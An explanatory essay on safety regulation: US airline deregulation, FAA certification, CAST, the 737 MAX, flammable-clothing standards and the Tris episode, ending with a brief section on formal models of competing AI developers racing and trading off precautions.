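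Later studies only partly agree. Raghavan and Rhoades (2005) examined 30 US airlines between 1980 and 2002 and, like Rose, found that more profitable airlines had fewer accidents, though the effect was not significant among the major ones. But Dionne and colleagues (1997) studied 120 Canadian airlines and found that higher margins went with more accidents among the smaller ones. One possible reason is that spending less on maintenance raises an airline's profits until something breaks. The same study found that small airlines that spent more on maintenance had fewer accidents, and that airlines whose debts exceeded their assets were less safe.

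## What safety rules and cooperation did to airline accidents

If airlines that are short of money take less care, price competition should cause more crashes. Economists can roughly test this using the deregulation of US airlines in 1978, a natural experiment in which events changed one condition and left the others roughly as they were. For the previous forty years, a federal agency called the Civil Aeronautics Board had controlled fares, decided which airlines could fly which routes, and kept out new national airlines. Borenstein and Rose (2014), in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*, explain that the Airline Deregulation Act ended these controls but left the FAA's safety rules in place.

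### Accidents after deregulation

Flying became safer after deregulation. A passenger on a domestic jet had a 1 in 2.5 million chance of dying on each flight between 1971 and 1978, and a 1 in 7.4 million chance between 1979 and 1986, according to a study by Barnett and Higgins that Rose reviews. But flying had been getting safer since the 1950s, so deregulation could still have slowed the improvement.

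Rose checked this with a regression of the form

log A = a + bt + cD,

where A is the number of accidents per million departures on large airlines, t is the year, and D is 0 before deregulation and 1 after it. If deregulation had caused more accidents than the earlier trend predicted, c would be positive. Rose found that c was not significantly different from zero. Nor was the result significant when she used the number of years since deregulation, which would have picked up a gradual decline in safety. Accidents ran slightly above the trend from 1987 to 1990, but four years were too few to rule out chance.

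The causes of accidents also give little sign that airlines were skimping. Oster and Zorn, whose work Rose also describes, classified each accident by the event that started it. Between 1970–78 and 1979–85, the established airlines' accident rate fell by 54%, and the rate of accidents that started with an equipment failure fell by 71%. Kennet followed 42 jet engines at seven airlines. After deregulation the airlines waited longer between workshop visits, but the engines were no more likely to shut down. Some of the maintenance that airlines gave up may have done little for safety.

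The FAA regulated safety both before and after 1978, so this experiment shows only what competition did while safety rules were in force.

### New airlines and overstretched inspectors

Deregulation let in many inexperienced airlines. Moses and Savage report that the number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985. Barnett and Higgins estimate that between 1979 and 1986, a passenger's risk of dying on a flight was 1 in 11.8 million on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new ones. But only three of the 19 had any passenger deaths, in one fatal crash each, and the new airlines carried so few people that these crashes were enough to make the whole group look dangerous.

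Other studies reached different conclusions. Evans found that new airlines had about half as many accidents per departure as established ones, perhaps because the FAA watched them more closely. Oster and Zorn found no significant difference on five of six measures, but new airlines had 0.90 fatal accidents per million departures, compared with 0.22 for established airlines. Rose's results may help reconcile these findings. In her data, more experienced airlines had clearly fewer fatal accidents, but experience made little difference to the total number of accidents. The results also depend on which airlines count as new. World Airways, which had two accidents in very few scheduled flights, is usually counted as new although it had flown charters for years.

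Moses and Savage's formula, in which safety depends on economic incentives, surveillance and shared infrastructure, helps explain what else could have gone wrong. Deregulation changed the incentives. It also brought more airlines, which needed more inspectors, and more flights, which needed more runways and air traffic controllers, so the government should have provided more of each. Suppose safety stood at 100 before deregulation and would have fallen to 97 with the best possible government response, but fell to 92 because the government did too little. Moses and Savage call the first three points a type I reduction, which comes from the new economic conditions and may be worth accepting in return for cheaper fares. The other five are a type II reduction, which is the government's fault and not an argument against competition.

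They found strong signs that the government had fallen behind. FAA inspectors per airline fell from 4 in 1978 to 1.5 in 1985, and an FAA official admitted that the agency left most routine inspections undone while it certified new airlines. The government had also dismissed most of its air traffic controllers for striking illegally in 1981, and the number of flights rose by 28% without any new major airport. The experiment was less clean than it first appears, because the safety rules stayed but their enforcement weakened.

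Accidents nevertheless continued to decline. That fits the argument of the economists Crandall and Winston (2008), in *Airlines are Safer than Ever*, that airlines know far more about their aircraft than the FAA does and that market pressure keeps them careful. Their examples are Air Florida, which went out of business after one of its planes crashed into the Potomac River in 1982, and ValuJet, which had to re-emerge as AirTran after its crash in the Everglades.

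Those penalties came too late for the people on board, and most airlines lose much less in share price and bookings after a crash. Official investigators also blamed the Air Florida crash partly on the FAA's poor surveillance of how the airline certified its pilots. Accidents fell while inspections lapsed, but this could equally be because newer aircraft needed less maintenance. Moses and Savage concluded that probably nobody will ever know how close the country came to a rise in accidents.

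### The commuter rules of 1978

Also in 1978, the FAA tightened the safety rules for commuter airlines, which fly small, mostly propeller-driven aircraft on short routes. It required better-qualified pilots, more crew training and more maintenance, and specified minimum equipment for the first time. Rose reports that passenger deaths per million boardings fell by more than half between 1970–78 and 1979–85. Most of the fall was in accidents caused by equipment failure, pilot error and weather, which the new rules were meant to prevent.

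This is the closest the American record comes to a test of a minimum standard. The standard's apparent success may have had other causes, because jets improved just as much over almost the same years without a similar overhaul of their rules. A jet passenger's risk of dying fell by about two-thirds, and jet accidents caused by equipment failure also fell faster than other jet accidents. Better technology or weather forecasting may have made both jets and commuter aircraft safer. But commuter airlines started with lower standards of training and equipment, so they might not have kept pace with the jets if the FAA had not changed their rules.

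The mix of commuter airlines may have changed as well. Moses and Savage report these death rates for 1979–85:

| Airlines | Passenger deaths per million boardings |
|---|---|
| 20 largest commuter airlines | 0.67 |
| Commuter airlines ranked 21–50 | 1.21 |
| Smaller commuter airlines | 4.08 |
| Large jet airlines | 0.38 |

If the 20 largest commuter airlines grew from carrying half of all commuter passengers to carrying 80%, the average death rate would fall by 43% even if no airline became safer. Large commuter airlines did take over many routes that jets stopped flying after deregulation, so some of the measured improvement may have come from such growth.

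A better test would compare similar airlines in the same years, some under the new rules and some not. The 1978 rules allowed such a comparison because they were stricter for larger commuter aircraft than for smaller ones.

Commuter airlines that flew as partners of Allegheny Airlines, later USAir, matched the jets' safety record between 1970 and 1980, mostly before the new rules could have had any effect. Rose doubts that easier routes and better aircraft fully explain this. The average commuter airline was therefore probably taking less care than it could have. The partners' higher standard appears to have come from Allegheny, a larger airline with a reputation to protect, rather than from a regulator.

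### Certificates, investigations and shared reports

The FAA checks compliance with its safety rules at several stages. Before a new type of aircraft can carry passengers, its manufacturer and the FAA agree on which safety requirements apply and how the company will show that it has met them. The company then does calculations, laboratory tests and test flights. If the FAA accepts the results, it certifies the design. It also approves the factory's production system, and each finished aircraft needs its own certificate of airworthiness. The airline needs a certificate too, and the FAA examines its finances, organisation, and plans for training crews and maintaining aircraft before issuing one. If a fault appears later, the FAA can order repairs or ground the aircraft, as it did with the DC-10.

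Airlines must also look for dangers themselves. According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), every scheduled US airline has needed a safety management system since March 2018. This is a set of procedures for finding hazards, reducing them and checking that the remedy works. For example, if an aircraft's tail strikes the runway on take-off, the airline must find the cause. If too many passengers were sitting at the back, it must change how it seats people, and FAA inspectors then check whether the new procedure works. This process standard lets each airline design a system to suit its own operations.

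When an accident happens, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the board began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. Congress separated the two in 1974 because an investigator inside the department might have to criticize the department's own rules. The NTSB determines the probable cause of each accident and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them. Of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed, 82% led to the action it wanted.

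Crashes are now too rare to reveal every danger, so the FAA also collects reports of mistakes that hurt nobody. In the late 1990s it began programmes in which pilots, mechanics and other staff could report honest mistakes without punishment. In 2017, for instance, an airline crew reported that they had landed on a taxiway at an airport with no control tower after seeing only the taxiway lights. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, and once the FAA knew this, the danger could be removed before another crew made the same mistake.

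People will report such mistakes only if they trust the FAA to protect them. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP)* (2003) sets out the agency's decision to exempt reports to one of these programmes from public disclosure. The agency's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) proposed similar secrecy for safety problems that companies report to a new national body, except those involving crime, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct. But the same reports could help passengers to tell careful airlines from careless ones. To learn about dangers sooner, the FAA gives up some of the pressure that informed customers might exert.

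### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

The FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) in 1997 to act on this kind of information. Its members include Boeing, Airbus, airline associations, pilots' unions and government agencies, according to a presentation published by ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. The members make decisions by consensus and carry them out voluntarily. The team studies data from many airlines, identifies a danger several of them share, agrees on a remedy and then checks whether it works.

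One such danger came from the system that warns pilots when they are flying too close to the ground. The system has almost eliminated a type of crash that used to be common, but voluntary reports showed that its alarm sometimes sounded when there was no danger, so pilots were starting to disregard it. Analysts worked out what was setting it off, CAST agreed on two changes, and pilots reported fewer false alarms. A single airline might have had too few false alarms to find the pattern.

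By 2018, CAST's members had adopted more than 100 safety measures. The FAA reports that the risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, or about 16% a year, and it credits new aircraft and regulations as well as CAST. The risk on domestic jets had already fallen by about 13% a year between the middle of 1971–78 and the middle of 1979–86, long before CAST existed. The two figures may not measure the same risk, but they suggest that much of the improvement could have happened without CAST. Keeping up the earlier pace would still have been an achievement, since the dangers that were easiest to remove had presumably gone first.

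CAST is also less voluntary than it sounds. FAA inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks that CAST identifies, and they may inspect an airline more often if it has not. An airline therefore saves less by ignoring CAST, which helps with the collective action problem.

### The 737 MAX

When a manufacturer develops a new aircraft, US law lets the FAA authorise the company's own employees to approve much of the work on the FAA's behalf. These employees know the design better than anyone at the FAA, which could not afford enough engineers to do the job alone. But they are also paid by the company whose work they approve.

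Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a new, more efficient Airbus. It wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing made it considerably more powerful during development. The FAA staff who decided how much training pilots needed did not know the full extent of this change, and the pilots' manuals did not describe the software.

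In the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, which killed 346 people, a false reading led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The FAA let the MAX keep flying after the first crash. After the second, the MAX was grounded for almost two years, according to the Cato Institute.

In 2020 a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA had in several cases failed to tell the agency about safety concerns. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Certification is supposed to have an expert inspect what passengers cannot see, but with the MAX, important facts were hidden from the expert too. Delegating this work to the manufacturer's employees lets the regulator use their knowledge, but it still needs enough engineers of its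 own to recognise a wrong or incomplete answer.

### The US record since 2024

US aviation has had several serious accidents since 2024, and official investigators have found weaknesses in oversight as well as at the companies involved.

| Date | Accident | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | A door plug tears off a Boeing 737 near Portland | 0 |
| January 2025 | An airliner and an army helicopter collide near Washington | 67 |
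| 2025 | A commuter aircraft crashes off Alaska | 10 |
| November 2025 | A cargo aircraft crashes in Louisville | 14 |
| September 2026 | A cargo aircraft runs off a runway in Miami | 5 |

The NTSB found that four bolts meant to hold the door plug were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. It blamed Boeing for failing to train and supervise its factory workers properly, and found that the FAA's inspections and audits had failed to make Boeing correct a recurring problem. ABC News' *Probe cites history of overweight flights, inadequate oversight in deadly crash* (2026) reports that the operator in the Alaska crash had a history of overweight flights and that federal investigators cited inadequate oversight. In Moses and Savage's terms, both were failures of surveillance.

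The collision near Washington was mainly a failure of shared infrastructure, which no airline could have fixed by itself. The NTSB found that helicopters on one route flew too close to aircraft using one of the airport's runways, and within six weeks of the collision it called for urgent changes.

The Miami accident killed people who had nothing to do with the flight. All five were in vehicles on the ground, according to KMUW's *Scene at Miami airport where five died described as 'utter devastation'* (2026). About 70 US airports have beds of crushable material that stop aircraft that overrun a runway, but Miami does not. The FAA does not require them where a runway has a 1,000-foot safety area. Investigators had not yet established the cause, so it is unclear whether such a bed would have saved those lives.

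These accidents do not show that flying has become more dangerous in the long run, because a single event can dominate the figures for years. One collision accounts for 67 of the 96 deaths in the table. Worldwide, airlines had one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–25, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–16, according to industry figures in Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024* (2026).

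### Safer flights and more dangerous roads

A safety rule that makes flying more expensive can increase deaths if it leads people to drive instead. The 2024 Cato Institute article defines the full price of a flight as the fare minus the value travellers place on its perceived safety. If a rule adds $10 to the fare, some people will drive if they value the extra safety at only $4, but more will fly if they value it at $15. A regulator that does too little can therefore also lead people to drive, by leaving them afraid of flying. According to the article, US regulators decided against requiring child seats on aircraft partly because families might have driven instead, since the requirement could have doubled the cost of flying for a family of four.

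The article says that driving is 100 times as deadly as flying per mile. This exaggerates the difference on short trips, because most of the danger in flying comes at take-off and landing, however far the aircraft goes. Oster and Zorn made a more useful comparison for 60 routes on which commuter airlines replaced jets:

| | Jet | Large commuter airline | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per million boardings | 0.38 | 0.67 | n/a |
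| Average take-offs per trip | 1.59 | 1.30 | n/a |
| Deaths per million trips | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.9–2.3 |

On these routes, driving was about two to three times as dangerous as flying with a large commuter airline. The commuter airlines were more dangerous than the jets they replaced, but they offered more than twice as many departures, which attracted some people who would otherwise have driven. Each driver who switched to flying offset the increase in expected deaths from about four or five former jet passengers.

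A safety rule could do more harm than good if higher fares led enough people to drive instead of fly. On the same figures, each million trips that moved from jets to cars would add about 1.5 deaths. A rule that prevented five deaths a year in the air would therefore cause more deaths than it prevented if it diverted more than about 3.3 million trips a year. On long routes, where few people would consider driving, a rule could raise fares much more before this happened.

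In the best-known national estimate, McKenzie and Warner calculated that deregulation, by making flying cheaper, reduced driving by almost 4%, or 43 billion car miles a year, and so prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year. Moses and Savage were not convinced, because oil prices rose sharply in the same period and could also have changed how much people drove, and because an earlier version of the analysis had found no significant effect. They suggested asking new airline passengers how they would otherwise have travelled.

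Rose thought the estimate was implausibly high. With two people in each car, 43 billion car miles would become 86 billion passenger miles in the air. Total airline traffic grew by only about 70 billion passenger miles between 1975 and 1980, and by 140 billion between 1975 and 1985, so most of the growth would have had to come from people who flew instead of driving. But she calculated that a shift one-fifth as large would still have saved more than 300 lives a year, more than the number of US airline passengers killed in any of the previous ten years.

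## Flammable clothing: the rules, their effects and their side effects

Aviation rules cover so many parts, people and procedures that it is hard to tell which rules saved lives. American law on flammable clothing is simpler because it relies mainly on two flame tests. Congress introduced a test for all clothing in 1953, and the government added a much stricter one for children's sleepwear in the 1970s.

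### The 1953 Act and its test

In the 1940s, American shops began selling sweaters of brushed rayon, whose fuzzy surface caught fire very easily. Several children died in these sweaters or in toy cowboy chaps made of long rayon pile. Congress responded with the Flammable Fabrics Act of 1953, which banned clothing and fabric "so highly flammable as to be dangerous when worn by individuals".

That phrase was open to dispute, so Congress also named a test, until then a voluntary commercial standard. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which now administers the test, describes it in *Standard for the Flammability of Clothing Textiles* (2008). A technician puts a strip of fabric in a draught-proof chamber, holds a flame to its surface for one second and times how long the fire takes to travel 127 millimetres. The result is the average for five strips. Under the Code of Federal Regulations,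 a plain fabric passes if the fire takes at least 3.5 seconds. The original pass mark was 4 seconds, but the Code records that an amendment lowered it in August 1954, less than two months after the standard took effect.

The test is easy to pass. A fabric can pass even if a flame moving at a steady speed would climb a 90-centimetre nightgown from hem to neck in about 25 seconds. The test doesn't require the fire to go out. The rule kept the most dangerous fuzzy fabrics off the market, but ordinary cotton passes even though it burns rapidly. Manufacturers don't have to test plain fabrics that weigh at least 2.6 ounces per square yard, a threshold most T-shirts exceed.

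The test procedure also became outdated. By 2008, nobody could buy the prescribed test chamber or soap. The dry-cleaning step broke another agency's rules because it used an open vessel of a solvent that causes cancer in animals, and CPSC staff had not followed it since 1986. Laboratories could keep testing fabrics because the standard accepted any alternative that was just as strict. The 2008 revision updated the method without changing which fabrics were likely to pass.

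### The sleepwear standards

In 1967 Congress allowed the government to set flammability standards for many more products. The Department of Commerce issued one in 1971 for children's sleepwear in sizes 0 to 6X, which fit children up to about six, and it took effect in 1972. The CPSC took over this work in 1973, and its nearly identical standard for sizes 7 to 14 took effect in 1975.

| | All clothing | Children's sleepwear |
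|---|---|---|
| Contact with the flame | 1 second | 3 seconds |
| Measurement | Time for the fire to travel 12.7 cm | Length of the char |
| Pass mark | At least 3.5 seconds for plain fabric | Average of no more than 17.8 cm |
| Cleaning | One dry-cleaning and one wash | Must still pass after 50 washes |
| Must the fire go out? | No | Yes |

The CPSC's *Standard for the Flammability of Children's Sleepwear* (1996) requires manufacturers to test prototypes before starting production and then to keep testing samples from the production line. No government laboratory approves the pyjamas before they go on sale. Skipping the tests is illegal even if the cloth would have passed, so the government can act against a careless firm before any child gets burned.

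To repeat the flammability test at home, a parent would need the oven and steel cabinet and would have to wash the pyjamas 50 times. Laboratories do this routinely, and the strict procedure makes the rule enforceable. Cotton and wool absorb moisture from the air, so the same cloth burns differently on damp and dry days. Drying every test strip in an oven removes that difference, so a manufacturer and an inspector in different cities should get similar results. They can settle a dispute by repeating a measurement, which regulators of AI models cannot yet do.

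Wool resists fire naturally, but it failed the sleepwear test after being dried in an oven. The chemist Arlene Blum and the biochemist Bruce Ames criticised the drying in *Flame-Retardant Additives as Possible Cancer Hazards* (1977). A footnote mentions that Ames had tried to set fire to an old woollen bathrobe and failed. The CPSC defended the drying on the grounds that the air in some heated homes and desert regions is very dry.

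The standards changed what parents could buy. In 1971, 56% of children's sleepwear was cotton and 27% was a blend of polyester and cotton. By 1975, 87% was synthetic, 13% was cotton and the blends had disappeared. Untreated cotton could not meet the standards, and treating it made it too expensive to compete with synthetics.

The law was much vaguer about which clothes it covered. It defined sleepwear as clothing intended mainly for sleeping or related activities, and excluded underwear and daywear. So many manufacturers asked whether their products counted that the CPSC issued policy statements in 1984 and a pamphlet with pictures. A firm whose pyjamas failed the flame test had an incentive to market them as something other than sleepwear.

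### What happened to burns

The effect on injuries is much harder to measure, partly because nobody had good figures. A federal report in 1972 linked flammable fabrics to 200,000 injuries and 4,000 deaths a year. Blum and Ames cited a later estimate of about 16,000 injuries and 500 deaths a year. They assumed that about a fifth of these involved children's nightwear, so the standards might prevent 3,000 injuries and 100 deaths a year. They warned that the later estimate could be several times too low.

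From 1980 to 1993, American emergency rooms treated about 90 children a year for burns associated with sleepwear and about 860 for burns associated with day clothes, according to the CPSC. The drop from 3,000 to 90 may overstate the effect of the standards, because the 3,000 was a rough guess for the whole country, while the 90 is an estimate of hospital visits. Many children had also started sleeping in T-shirts, and a burn in a T-shirt could count as a daywear injury. In 2000 the CPSC linked loose cotton clothing to nearly 300 children's burns a year, though that figure may include burns unrelated to bedtime.

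The evidence on deaths is similar. The IAFC, the fire chiefs' association, cites an estimate by the National Fire Protection Association that ten times as many children would have died in sleepwear fires without the 1972 standard. Between 1980 and 1993, about four children under 15 died each year in fires associated with clothing of any kind. Even if all four were wearing sleepwear, a tenfold difference would mean that the standards saved about 36 lives a year, far fewer than the 100 that Blum and Ames thought possible.

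The CPSC reported that deaths from fires that began with clothing fell from 311 in 1980 to 129 in 2004, counting people of all ages. The general clothing test cannot explain much of this fall, because its pass mark had not changed since 1954. The children's sleepwear standards cannot explain much of it either, because the death rate rises with age. More likely causes are that fewer people smoked, more homes had smoke alarms and more everyday clothes were synthetic. Those changes would also have protected children in pyjamas, so the standards are not the only reason for the low number of sleepwear burns.

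A better study would compare burns in sleepwear with burns in day clothes before and after 1972, since smoking and smoke alarms affect both. The CPSC (1977) compared children who had been burned and reported that those wearing flame-resistant sleepwear had significantly less severe injuries than those wearing other sleepwear. This is more direct evidence that the cloth works, although the two groups of families may have differed in other ways.

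Economists soon tried to weigh these benefits against the cost. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Flammability Standards for Children's Sleepwear and Clothing* (Hyman, Smith and Dardis, 1976) examined the larger sizes a year after their standard took effect. The cost per life saved depends heavily on how many deaths the standard prevents. Blum and Ames reported that flame-proofing added 10–30% to the price of a garment. In an invented example, if 50 million children each got two $5 garments a year and flame-proofing added 20%, families would pay an extra $100 million a year. That would be $1 million per life if it saved 100 lives a year and $10 million if it saved ten, without counting any nonfatal burns prevented.

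Linneman (1979), in *A Case Study of the Impacts of Consumer Safety Regulation*, met the same difficulty with a related rule. Since 1973, manufacturers have had to show that lighted cigarettes will not set their mattresses on fire. Linneman estimated that the extra safety was worth between $1 million and $106 million, depending on the assumptions, and that the standard cost at least $5 million to $66 million. The net effect could therefore range from a loss of $65 million to a gain of $101 million. Linneman also found strong evidence that the standard moved wealth from small mattress makers to large ones, as one would expect if testing costs were a heavier burden for small firms.

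### Did product standards work in general?

In *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985), the economist Kip Viscusi tried to measure the overall effect of the CPSC's work, using national accident figures and hospital data on particular products. He found no clear evidence that the agency had made consumers safer, and any benefit was too small to estimate reliably.

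Viscusi's most surprising result concerned safety caps, meant to keep children from opening bottles of medicine and other poisons. Poisonings from products with caps did not fall below their earlier trend, and poisonings from related products without caps increased. Viscusi thought parents had become less careful, for example by leaving the caps off, though he could not fully separate this effect from other changes in the 1970s. Peltzman described the same kind of offsetting behaviour among drivers.

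Other critics drew broader conclusions. The economist Clifford Winston, whose article with Crandall credited market pressure for airline safety, has claimed that agencies of this kind brought no discernible gain. The Cato Institute's *Why Regulate Consumer Product Safety* (1991) found no reliable public evidence that any CPSC policy had saved a life. In 2002 Viscusi and a co-author took the milder view that health and safety regulation had largely failed to achieve what was first promised, but that many of those promises had been unrealistic.

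National statistics can easily miss a real benefit. Suppose accidents at home kill 20,000 people a year, and the CPSC's standards cover products involved in 1,000 of those deaths. If the standards prevent a fifth of those 1,000 deaths, they save 200 lives a year but reduce the national total by only 1%. A slightly colder winter could hide a drop that small. Viscusi himself pointed out that the CPSC's rules dealt with only a small part of the problem.

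Standards for durable goods also take years to have their full effect. In 2007 the CPSC introduced another mattress standard, for fires started by open flames, which had been causing about 95 deaths a year. The researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) who helped develop it did not know for years whether it worked, because people rarely replace their mattresses. If a tenth of mattresses are replaced each year, even a perfect standard would cut deaths from 95 to about 86 after one year, and the number could change by that much by chance.

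Some studies did find a benefit. In a review of this research, Ross Petty cites a 1983 Consumer Federation of America report that compared deaths and injuries before and after the CPSC began work. He also cites a 1986 study by Zick and colleagues, who concluded that the federation had overstated the agency's effect by 155%. Correcting for this would still leave about 39% of the original estimate. The CPSC also reports that smouldering mattress fires have declined since the 1973 standard, although a fall in smoking would have had the same result.

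Winston's claim therefore describes the national figures fairly, but it does not show that the rules failed. There is good evidence that the standards changed the cloth used in children's sleepwear and some evidence that the new cloth made burns less severe, but the number of lives saved is unknown.

### Tris

The sleepwear standards let manufacturers choose how to make cloth flame-resistant. For polyester, the cheapest convenient way was to coat it with tris(2,3-dibromopropyl) phosphate, or Tris. By 1977 about half of all children's sleepwear contained Tris, at up to 10% of the fabric's weight.

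A technicality about burning drips increased the demand for Tris. Polyester resists fire fairly well, but it melts and drips. The standard for smaller children restricted burning drips but the one for older children did not, so manufacturers had to add Tris only to the smaller sizes. Blum and Ames cited evidence that the drips were not a significant burn hazard.

They were more worried about the coating. A 200-gram pair of pyjamas could easily carry 6 grams of Tris on its surface, where it might rub off on a child's skin or come off when the child sucked a sleeve. Three washes would have removed much of this without making the cloth less flame-resistant, but manufacturers reportedly did not wash the pyjamas before selling them because washing was expensive and shoppers liked clothes to look new.

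Ames had developed a quick way to find chemicals that damage genes. His laboratory used a strain of *Salmonella* bacteria that cannot grow without a nutrient called histidine. A technician puts about a billion of these bacteria on a plate with the chemical and some liver extract, because the liver can turn a harmless substance into a harmful one. Some mutations let the bacteria grow without histidine, and each bacterium with such a mutation grows into a visible colony. The more colonies appear, the more mutations the chemical has caused.

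About 90% of the known carcinogens that Ames's laboratory had tested caused mutations, while very few harmless chemicals did. Tris caused more mutations than several substances known to cause cancer in people. Blum and Ames concluded that Tris was probably a carcinogen and that manufacturers should stop using it. They accepted that only animal studies could provide stronger evidence, and the National Cancer Institute was already running one.

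Blum and Ames also argued that even a tiny risk of cancer could outweigh the protection against fire. If the standards saved 100 of America's 50 million children each year, then over 14 years of childhood they would save about 1 child in 36,000. If Tris eventually killed more than 1 in 36,000 of the children who wore it, it would kill more people than it saved. A study of a few hundred animals could not rule out a risk that small. They noted that such a study might easily miss a chemical that caused tumours in up to 5% of animals.

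Nobody had to test whether Tris caused cancer before it went on sale. The CPSC told Blum and Ames that it could set flammability standards but could not require cancer tests of the chemicals manufacturers used to meet them. Chemical companies usually ran only short-term tests for poisoning.

Frank Daniher, an industry chemist, later told Retro Report that the article "came out of nowhere", and asked how bacteria could predict cancer in humans. It was a reasonable question, but the National Cancer Institute's two-year study soon found that rats and mice fed Tris developed cancer. In April 1977, three months after the article appeared, the CPSC acted on petitions from the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, and banned the sale of children's clothing containing Tris. The agency knew of no case of Tris causing cancer in a person.

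About 18 million garments treated with Tris were then on sale, and families may have owned another 120 million. Manufacturers had to buy back the unsold stock, and parents could get a refund for anything they had not yet washed. But labels did not have to name the flame retardant, and the CPSC admitted that there was no certain way to tell whether polyester pyjamas contained Tris. Because of the standards, parents no longer had to judge how cloth burns, which they could not do, but manufacturers had met the standards with a chemical that parents could not detect either.

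The ban did not cover garments that families had already washed, because the CPSC thought three or more washes removed much of the Tris. *Children absorb tris-BP flame retardant from sleepwear* (Blum, Gold and colleagues, 1978) reports urine tests on ten children who were wearing or had worn treated sleepwear. All ten samples contained a substance that the body makes from Tris and that, like Tris, causes mutations. Eight of the children were wearing well-washed sleepwear. Ten children are too few to show how much harm the absorbed Tris did, but the result casts doubt on the decision to leave washed pyjamas in use.

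Some manufacturers switched to a similar chemical, chlorinated Tris. Laboratory studies soon found that it caused mutations too, and manufacturers stopped using it in children's pyjamas in the 1970s. The campaign group Toxic-Free Future (2016) reports that manufacturers later used it widely in foam products to replace other flame retardants that they were phasing out. California listed it as a carcinogen in 2011.

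A less demanding policy might have avoided the problem. A national commission on fire prevention had proposed labelling most fabrics and banning only the most dangerous, so that parents could choose. Blum and Ames replied that many parents, especially poorer ones, would not pay extra for flame-resistant clothes, and that protecting the poor was one of the main reasons for making the standard compulsory. The government could also have kept the standard compulsory but relaxed its limit on drips, or firms could have used fibres such as modacrylic, which resist fire without added chemicals.

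### The 1996 exemptions

Many parents still wanted cotton, and by the early 1990s they were putting children to bed in underwear, large T-shirts and other untreated cotton clothes that the sleepwear standards did not cover. A loose T-shirt is more dangerous than snug pyjamas of the same cloth because it can swing into a flame. The strict sleepwear standards thus led some families to use clothes that met only the weak 1953 test, much as a costly airline rule can lead some travellers to drive.

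In 1993 the CPSC stopped enforcing the standards against skin-tight garments labelled as underwear and asked the public whether to relax them permanently. It received more than 2,100 comments, over a third of them identical form letters, and almost all favoured a change. In 1996 the commissioners voted two to one, with their chairman, Ann Brown, against, to exempt tight-fitting sleepwear and garments for babies aged nine months or younger.

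The legal argument was that the Flammable Fabrics Act allows standards only for products that present an unreasonable risk. For babies, the evidence was a 1978 review of ten cases in which sleepwear was associated with the injury or death of a child under one. Nine were fires that engulfed the whole house, and the tenth involved a home-made garment. For tight-fitting sleepwear, CPSC staff had found virtually no injuries in which a small flame set fire to the garment.

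The strength of that second finding depends on how many children wore tight-fitting sleepwear. At 90 burns a year, there were about 1,260 sleepwear burns between 1980 and 1993. If 5% of sleepwear had been tight-fitting and just as dangerous as the rest, it would have been involved in about 63 of those burns, and the CPSC would probably have noticed. If only 0.5% had been tight-fitting, it would have been involved in about six, and the agency might have missed all of them because it estimates national totals from a sample of hospitals.

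Doctors and firefighters objected. Cusick, Grant and Kucan (1997), in *Children's sleepwear*, warned that the change could increase the number of children burned or killed. Other critics expected parents to buy snug pyjamas a size or two too large, according to Reason's *The Pajama Game* (1998). Manufacturers complained instead that the size limits were so tight that nobody would want the pyjamas.

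The worry about larger sizes was reasonable, because the exemption returned part of the responsibility for safety to the buyer. Snug cotton pyjamas protect a child only if they fit, whereas flame-resistant ones protect her even if the parent has never heard of the rule. The CPSC had nevertheless dropped its plan for a permanent label warning that the cloth was not flame-resistant. GAO's *Consumer Education Efforts for Revised Children's Sleepwear Safety Standard* (1999) covered visits to 70 stores in 14 cities. Nearly three-quarters of the brand selections of snug-fitting garments had removable labels, but fewer than 16% of the stores displayed a brochure or sign about the subject. The CPSC made both hangtags and permanent labels compulsory from June 2000.

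In 1999 Congress ordered the CPSC to consider reversing the change, but the agency kept it. That year Congress's auditors judged the injury data too poor to show the change's effect. The CPSC then worked with burn specialists to collect details of 475 clothing burns in children treated at hospital burn centres between 2003 and 2005. Its staff found no evidence that the exemptions had increased the risk. This counts against the critics' prediction of many more burns, though it does not rule out a small increase.

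The exemptions remain in force. Sleepwear larger than the nine-month size and up to size 14 must either pass the 1970s flame test or be tight-fitting, meaning within set measurements at the chest, waist, seat, upper arm, thigh, wrist and ankle. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an exempt one-piece garment for a baby can be no longer than 64.8 centimetres, and neither part of a two-piece garment can be longer than 40 centimetres. Exempt garments must still pass the 1953 test for ordinary clothing. The line between sleepwear and other clothes still causes trouble, and the CPSC has had to write to manufacturers and shops to remind them that children's "loungewear" counts as sleepwear.

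## Models of competing AI developers

Economists can check their theories about airlines and nightwear against decades of data on crashes and burn injuries. Frontier AI is too new for that, so much of the research on its developers uses formal models to work out what firms would do under certain assumptions. These models do not measure what real companies do, and two sound models can lead to opposite advice because their assumptions differ.

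### A race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, so a team that takes less is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. The EA Forum's *AI race* notes that the model fits any technology where the first team to develop it gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and teams can speed up by relaxing precautions.

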